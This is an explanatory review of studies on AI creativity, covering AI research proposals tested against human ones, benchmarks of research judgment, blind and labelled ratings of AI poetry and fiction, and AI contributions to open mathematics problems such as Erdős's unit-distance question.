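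The AI system searched for related papers and then generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. All but about 200 per topic nearly repeated earlier ones. The system then ranked its proposals in a tournament, with the model choosing the better of two in each match. Reviewers saw 49 human proposals, the 49 AI proposals that the model ranked highest, and 49 that Si picked by hand from the same pool.

The researchers worried that differences in topic or writing style could distort the scores. For example, reviewers might find the model's ideas dull simply because it chose safe topics. So the researchers limited every idea to prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model, and to one of seven topics such as bias, coding or mathematics. Each human writer picked a topic, and the system produced an idea on the same one. All proposals followed the same template. A language model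 then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that this had not changed the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by the model | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
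| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as a data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could have been due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed them in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether one half's best and worst ideas matched the other half's. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for papers at a major AI conference, where reviewers can see the results. Overall scores for the ideas correlated strongly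 with how exciting the reviewers found them (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought they were (0.10).

### Scores after testing

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had thought of it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

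| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse.

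The scores fell mainly because reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers looked at the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The larger drop for AI ideas doesn't seem to be due to researchers carrying them out badly. In six cases researchers replaced a planned study of human judgments with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the AI ideas still lost significantly more when Si and colleagues left out those six. Reviewers also thought that both kinds of project had followed the original idea about equally well.

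The drop in the AI ideas' novelty scores is the strangest result, because carrying out a method doesn't make it less new. The human ideas' novelty scores hardly moved, even though they faced the same reviewers and the same delay, so stricter reviewing or similar work published in the meantime is unlikely to explain the drop. The first reviewers probably mistook some other quality of the AI proposals for novelty.

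A proposal's score before testing was also a poor predictor of its score afterwards. The correlation was weak on most measures and moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. In this small sample, funding the AI proposals rated most exciting might have led to worse results than choosing at random.

Both studies covered only prompting research, which is cheap and quick to test. The scores given after testing were still opinions, though at least they were about results.

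### Copies that ordinary review missed

Some of the AI proposals seemed new because the reviewers didn't recognise the originals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals made with the code from the 2024 study, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate the whole research process.

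The experts gave a score of 5 if a document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if a large part of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 5 for 14% of the documents and a score of 4 for another 10%, or 24% in total. Including cases where the authors couldn't be reached, the total is 36%. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

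One of the copies was a published example from the 2024 study, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It matched a 2023 paper on how to estimate a language model's confidence in its answers, but with the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study missed this, though not through carelessness. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to argue that a proposal wasn't new. But they had to score each proposal on several qualities in about half an hour, which is a different task from finding one particular source under different terminology.

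Software did worse at detecting copying. The idea generator had its own check for copying, which discarded only about 1% of its proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. A model given both the copy and the original recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the original with an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it was given.

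The 14% figure is more reliable than the 24%. A method that combines parts of two or three earlier papers may deserve no credit, but it could also be combinational creativity if nobody had put those parts together before and the result is useful. People who have been told to look for copying may also see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. The study also included no human proposals for the experts to judge under the same instructions, so we don't know how many of those would have failed.

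### Choosing experiments

These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones are much better at some parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem of the kind AI developers work on. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

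The score compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be anywhere from slight to very large. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results have been doubling about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

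### Judging proposals

Models are much less impressive when they judge a proposal without seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to say which one experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Sometimes one of them had misread the proposal or didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher felt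 strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with the recorded preference on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. The others got close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

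Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This matters most when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Accuracy so far below chance suggests a systematic error rather than just a lack of knowledge, and this error at least looks fixable.

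There is also some evidence that models undervalue novelty when they review. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

The weakness of TASTE is that its right answers are researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the 2025 experiment gives good reason to doubt that experts can tell from a proposal how the work will turn out. A model that disagreed with the researchers could therefore occasionally be right but be marked wrong.

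In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead give models the research literature up to 2025, have them write proposals, and measure how closely these match what researchers published in 2026. The models fall well short of human researchers on this measure. But a good idea that nobody published in 2026 counts as a miss, so the benchmark could penalise the most original proposals. The airline test had the same problem, because its answer key didn't allow for a solution that its authors hadn't thought of.

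### Why good ideas and poor rankings go together

Models can beat experts at choosing experiments and still be nearly useless at judging proposals, partly because these are different tasks. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure the research judgment of language models, separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance and tests only tactical taste. TASTE is mostly about strategic taste.

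The more important difference is that a model gets feedback on its choices in TasteVal but not in TASTE. If it picks a bad experiment in TasteVal, it soon sees a bad result and can try something else. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors makes a similar distinction between taste in research that is easy to verify and in research that is hard to verify.

A system with good feedback can succeed with little judgment. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks a model for 20 ways of loading its vans, and two of them would work. If a reliable simulation can test all 20 overnight, the pharmacists will find both, even if the model cannot predict which ones will work. If each plan needs a month's trial with real medicines, they may be able to try only one, and then the model's ranking of the plans matters a great deal.

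A simple model of choice shows how much. Give each bad plan a weight of 1 and each good plan a weight of w, and suppose that the judge picks a plan with probability proportional to its weight. When the judge compares one good plan with one bad plan, the chance of choosing correctly is w / (w + 1). The chance that the judge's first choice out of all 20 is a good one is

2w / (2w + 18)

Choosing at random would pick a good plan 10% of the time. A judge who is right in 60% of pairs has w = 1.5 and picks a good plan 14% of the time. A judge who is right in 77% of pairs has w ≈ 3.3 and picks a good plan 27% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE and the human researchers scored 77%, although the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not success. Even the better judge would usually pick a plan that doesn't work, while the simulation would find both good plans every time.

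The 2024 study showed the same gap between generating ideas and selecting them. Si and the model each chose 49 ideas from the same AI-generated pool, but only 17 ideas were in both selections, and reviewers gave Si's a higher average overall score. The model had passed over some of the ideas that reviewers would have liked best.

### Separate checks for novelty, value and source

A single score for how creative a proposal looks combines the answers to several questions that need different evidence. One question is whether anyone has done the work before. Reviewers who score general quality are bad at answering this, so a laboratory should ask someone who knows the field to check, and tell them to assume that an earlier version exists. Software can help once that person has found some likely papers, because models are fairly good at comparing two documents. Checking human proposals in the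 same way would be fairer and would show how often they match earlier work.

A laboratory that only wants to avoid repeating old work doesn't need to know where the idea came from. But someone who wants to know whether the system can think of new methods has to find out whether it had access to the paper its proposal matches. A record of the papers it retrieved would settle some cases, and its training data might settle others. A journal has to make sure the earlier authors get credit whether or not the system had access to their paper.

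Value usually takes the longest to establish. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof at once, but most research ideas have to be tried, which is expensive. A review in the 2024 study cost $25, while carrying out one idea in the follow-up cost about $2,660 in pay, before any computing. People understandably rely on reviews, but a small test could cost much less than carrying out the whole idea. Many of the AI ideas lost points because they barely improved on a simple existing method, which a few hours of work on a small sample might have revealed.

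Small trials can also catch good ideas that reviewers would reject. A laboratory that tests only its highest-rated proposals will find some that were rated too high but almost none that were rated too low. Si and colleagues could compare scores before and after testing because they assigned ideas at random, regardless of their scores. A laboratory could do something similar on a smaller scale by reserving part of its budget for a random selection of low-rated proposals. Some of these will look hopeless, but Mario Krenn would also have ruled out the ten-dimensional photon experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe.

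## Poems and stories judged blind and by label

Experiments can eventually show whether a research idea works, but a poem's value lies in its effect on readers, so finding out whether it is good requires asking people. Their answers depend partly on the poem, but also on how much poetry they know, how easy the poem is to follow and who they think wrote it. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by hiding the author's identity or giving readers a false one.

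### ChatGPT against famous poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment, which the *Washington Post* covered under a headline beginning "ChatGPT is a poet". They had ChatGPT 3.5, a now very dated model, write short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, regardless of quality, and compared them with five of the poet's own lesser-known poems (Davis, 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*).

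In the first experiment, 1,634 people read ten poems each and did slightly worse than chance at guessing which were by a human. According to Nature Asia's press release, the five poems readers were least likely to attribute to a human were all by human poets.

In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Of these, 230 were told nothing about who wrote the poems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed this group's answers in *Beauty Is Human*. When asked how good each poem was on a scale from 1 to 7, these readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. They then guessed who had written each poem and were right 47.3% of the time.

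Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI poems. Porter and Machery also suggest that people expect to prefer human poetry, so when they like a poem, they take this as a sign that a human wrote it.

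The reanalysis fits this explanation. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that the reader would call it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, with about the same increase for AI and human poems. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online test of 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a human had made it. However, neither dataset shows whether the liking or the belief came first, because people may also like a work more when they already suspect a human made it.

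Davis doesn't accept that the poems were indistinguishable. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems had a simple rhyme scheme and four-line stanzas. A rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB classifies about 88% of the poems correctly. Most readers wouldn't have known to look for this, since 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. The more experienced readers did no better, but Davis suspects they would all have scored highly if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

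Davis also noticed that some of the poems were copied in part or in full. One of the "Chaucer" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of the "Dickinson" poems began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson. Crediting ChatGPT with originality for either poem would be a false positive, and asking readers how much they enjoyed the poem could not reveal the error.

In more recent tests, people still find it hard to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a poem. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates called human poems human 54% of the time and AI poems human 52% of the time. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry correctly identified 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper concludes that there has been a "complete breakdown of traditional creative limits between human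 and AI", which goes much too far. People can also fail to tell a dull AI poem from a dull human one, so this kind of test gives little evidence of how creative either is.

### The same text with a different label

A cleaner way to measure the effect of authorship is to give everyone the same text and change only what they believe about its origin. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this in 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that people who believed AI was involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average. A story that would otherwise get 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

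*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes attempts to remove this penalty. The researchers told readers about the abilities of AI, gave the program a name and a gender, and presented it as a tool that a human writer had used, but nothing worked reliably. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that readers found the writing less authentic.

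The penalty wasn't always the same. In the main analysis of one experiment with 2,755 people, described in the study's *Online Appendix*, the label significantly lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality. In another experiment, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens.

A smaller experiment found no clear effect of the label, but its results are compatible with these. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attributed to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", attributed to Claude, or with no author named. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences could have been due to chance. The rating with the AI label was about 4% lower than with the human label, which is close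 to the penalty in the larger study, and an experiment of this size can't reliably detect such a small effect.

The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought the story had taken. They estimated 148 minutes for J. Taylor and six for Claude. Readers who thought the story had taken more work also tended to enjoy it more. This was also true among those who believed Claude had written it.

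Other experiments found larger effects. In Porter and Machery's experiment, people who thought a human had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who thought an AI had, but the human label also named a well-known poet, so fame may explain some of the difference. For visual art, the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* found small average effects on emotional responses and evaluation, and a moderate one on judgments of knowledge and meaning.

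AI judges can be more biased than people. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles. For a given style, 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's passage, in English translation, or GPT-4's matched it better.

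| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's passage | AI models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. These effects are 0.28 and 0.70 on Cohen's h, a common scale for differences between percentages, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The models' bias was about as strong when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it didn't depend on Queneau's fame. Developers often use language models to grade creative writing, and they should hide the author's identity from the models when they do.

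Whether readers are wrong to rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written depends on what they mean to judge. If they are judging how original the text is, the label is irrelevant, and changing their rating because of it is an error. But some readers may be judging whether the text expresses somebody's experience, and for them the label is important information. Researchers who ask only for a rating of "creativity" can't tell which of the two a reader is judging.

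### What experts saw in 2023

Non-experts also tend to disagree with one another about creative work. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that even when non-experts agree, their ratings don't match those of experts very well. Researchers therefore often use Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, which relies on the collective judgment of experts in the field.

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, combined this technique with an older psychological test. People taking the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking come up with ideas, which are scored on fluency (the number of relevant ideas), flexibility (the number of different categories they fall into), originality (their rarity) and elaboration (their detail). In the new version, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, an expert assesses a finished story on the same four qualities by answering 14 yes-or-no questions.

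Ten creative writers used a set of tests to judge 48 stories by professional authors and language models. The AI stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professionals' stories. The researchers also had language models judge the stories, and none of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the ten writers'.

The yes-or-no questions show where a story fails, which a single score for creativity doesn't. The result is about stories that models from 2023 wrote without further training on literature.

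### What changed after fine-tuning

Two years later, researchers could test some of the same experts' objections on models that had learned from particular authors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and some examples. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, continuing its training each time on one author's complete works.

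Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without being told which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 expert readers had the same kind of training as the writers, and the 516 general readers had been to college.

The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds ratio is

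OR = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' odds ratio for the quality of the prompted models' writing was 0.13, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. That is a preference of nearly three to one for the human writers, though the odds ratio could be misread as about eight to one. The table converts the other results in the same way.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
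|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |

The experts went from clearly preferring the human writing to slightly preferring the AI's, and general readers liked the AI's writing even more. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers.

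Fine-tuning seems to explain the reversal. The use of newer models doesn't, because the prompted models in this study were also newer than those of 2023 and the experts still rejected their work. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector scored as more obviously artificial. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship, and their contribution was close to zero after fine-tuning.

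The experts may have disliked the writing itself, or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the work down for being a chatbot's, as people did in the experiments with labels. Fine-tuning removed the clichés and also made the author harder to recognise, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

The 2023 and 2025 studies also measured different things. The first compared whole stories with professional work on 14 tests, while the second had readers choose between short imitations. A good imitation of Han Kang is valuable, but training a model on everything she has written makes it harder to tell how much of the result is new. The human writers were imitating her too, so they weren't writing in their own voices. The 2025 results are therefore better evidence that the models could write well than that they could write something original.

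Still, GPT-4o could write prose that experts admire when it was fine-tuned, at a median cost of $81 per author, even though the prompted passages had suggested otherwise. A poor result from ordinary prompting shows what most users will get, but it doesn't set a limit on what the model can do. The success of the fine-tuned version also doesn't mean that someone who types a request into a chatbot will get writing of that quality.

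### Measuring creativity with a list of words

Psychologists have tried to avoid disagreements between judges by using tests that a computer can score. One of the most common is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. It is meant to measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas.

The computer represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on how people use the word in a large collection of text. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance across all pairs, usually multiplied by 100:

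score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ)

Suppose someone lists only three words, "cat", "dog" and "treaty". The distances are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and treaty, and 0.8 for dog and treaty. The average is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63, which gives a score of 63. If they replace "dog" with "gravel" and the three distances become 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the score rises to 90. The calculation is the same for ten words, which have 45 pairs.

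Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on a divergent-thinking test. A more recent comparison in *Scientific Reports* was less favourable to the models, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings across divergent-thinking tests contradictory and suggests that differences in method explain this. In one of the studies it lists, models produced more varied interpretations of a figure than people did, but people's answers seemed more creative to judges, and the best people beat the models on both measures.

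The main objection to the Divergent Association Task is that it measures word choice. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that, according to research on people, the task mostly captures novelty, which is only one part of creativity. To see how high a score novelty alone could earn, the researchers compared language models with a program that picks random words from a dictionary database. Such a program has no ideas, but its words are usually only loosely related. Chen and Ding found that having the models choose words more randomly could raise their scores, except for GPT-4's, but made their answers less stable.

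Writers need to make distant ideas fit together, which the test doesn't measure. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the task has no convergent component, meaning nobody has to narrow the possibilities down to an answer that works. Someone who lists "cat", "gravel" and "treaty" may have the start of a good story, but a high score is weak evidence that they could write it. A model may also have learned how the test works from papers in its training data.

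### Good stories that resemble one another

All the judges so far read one text or a pair at a time, which hides a weakness that shows up only across many texts. Suppose 40 entrants in a short-story competition ask the same model for an idea, and it suggests a lonely lighthouse keeper every time. A judge may find one of these stories charming and original when reading it alone, but not after reading all 40, even though the story itself is no worse.

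Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a milder version of this effect. They let some writers get ideas for a short story from a language model, while others worked alone. Six hundred readers then made 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. They found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to each other than those written alone.

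Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, but if many do so, readers end up with a narrower range of stories. The similarity also reduces how much credit the model deserves. A lighthouse keeper might be new to history the first time the model suggests one, but not the fortieth, so a system that keeps offering the same good idea shows less creative ability than its ratings suggest.

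Using a different model may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each open-ended request, then counted how many models had produced the 50 most similar of those 1,250 answers. The average was about eight. It would have been one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 by chance if the models had been interchangeable, so the models overlapped considerably but were far from identical.

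*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged three of the earlier paper's other claims. The earlier paper's best-known example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at what each answer compared time to and tried several statistical methods, but none of these analyses supported the claim of two groups.

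Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the original paper's measure of sameness, which compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. They conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from this comparison, although some of it remains. A fairer test would compare the models' answers with those of many people responding to the same request.

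Finally, they dispute the claim that only changes to training can solve the problem. They found that different prompting reliably made the answers more varied, so how similar the answers are depends partly on how people use the model, as does the quality of the prose in the fine-tuning study. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. More varied answers may also be worse, so a competition organiser who tried such prompts would still have to read the stories to judge their quality.

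## Open problems in mathematics solved in 2026

Mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing about whether a proof is correct, whereas readers may never agree about whether a story is good. Novelty is also easier to establish in mathematics. *Creative Priming* (2026), a paper on making language models more original, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that an idea is new to history, except on a narrow set of problems such as open conjectures. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. If specialists have looked for a proof for decades without finding one, a model that produces one is very unlikely to have copied it.

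AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, and people still disagree about whether the solutions are creative. Since the proofs are correct and the answers are new, the disagreement must be about something else.

### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He later offered $300 for a proof or disproof of his guess at the answer, and raised the prize to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*.

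Small cases are easy to draw. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit, so all three pairs are one unit apart. Four points have six pairs. Four of those pairs are one unit apart in a square with sides of one unit, and five are in a shape made of two such triangles that share a side. All six can't be one unit apart on a flat surface, because four points that are all equally far apart form a triangular pyramid.

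For larger numbers of points, grids do well. A 10 × 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 pairs of points at that distance. You can get more pairs by shrinking the grid until a chess knight's move (two steps in one direction and one sideways) is one unit long. A point in the middle is then one unit from eight others instead of four.

| Arrangement | Pairs one unit apart, for 100 points | Pairs for large n |
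|---|---|---|
| Points in a line, neighbours one unit apart | 99 | n − 1 |
| Square grid, neighbours one unit apart | 180 | about 2n |
| Square grid, knight's moves one unit long | 288 | about 4n |

Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions. If five steps make one unit, a point has 12 partners, because going three steps across and four up also covers a distance of five. Erdős showed that by choosing the distance well, you can make the number of pairs grow like

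n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, although very slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so that any improvement on an exponent of 1 would always fade away as n increased. Most mathematicians agreed with him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that it can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny for any number of points someone might draw. With a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, and the knight's-move grid does better. But a fixed positive exponent eventually exceeds one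 that shrinks to zero. The maximum is still unknown, and the best upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

### What the proof took from earlier work

The point a steps across and b steps up in Erdős's grid can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called Gaussian integers, split into prime factors as whole numbers do, and the factors of a squared distance determine how many directions that distance occurs in. A knight's move covers a squared distance of 1² + 2² = 5, which splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and occurs in eight directions. A squared distance of 65, which is 5 × 13, has more factors of this kind and occurs in 16. Erdős's method amounts to choosing a squared distance with a great many such factors.

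The model's proof keeps this idea but replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems called algebraic number fields. These have richer symmetries, so they can produce many more pairs at a distance of one. To show that suitable fields exist, the proof uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, two tools that algebraic number theorists knew well.

The starting point came from Erdős, and the tools came from another branch of mathematics. The new elements were the use of those tools on this question, the resulting arrangements, and the conclusion that Erdős was wrong. This fits Boden's category of combinational creativity, and the combination clearly served a purpose. Noga Alon, who works on such problems at Princeton, called the answer surprising and the use of number theory "elegant and clever".

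The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* gives a less flattering explanation. It credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and then putting considerable effort into applying known approaches until one worked. It adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Persistence probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Alon believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and some of them must have been persistent. Anyone applying known approaches also has to choose which to try, and hardly anyone had expected this one to be relevant.

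OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the proof early and published their reactions, so their praise should be discounted somewhat. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting "in itself", not just as a sign of what might come later.

### A counterexample that a reader can check

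In July 2026 an AI system contributed to the disproof of another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, and part of the disproof is simple enough to check by hand. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together always go to different places. The conjecture says that points far apart must then go to different places as well, so you can always reverse the map.

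Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, wrote out the counterexample on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers (z₁, z₂, z₃) into three others, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the last of the three outputs is

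2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

For the second point this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required, and the other checks are about as quick. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

Checking the map is much easier than finding it. It has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have contained terms of up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant had to cancel. Tao's formula gives 1,329 such conditions, while three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

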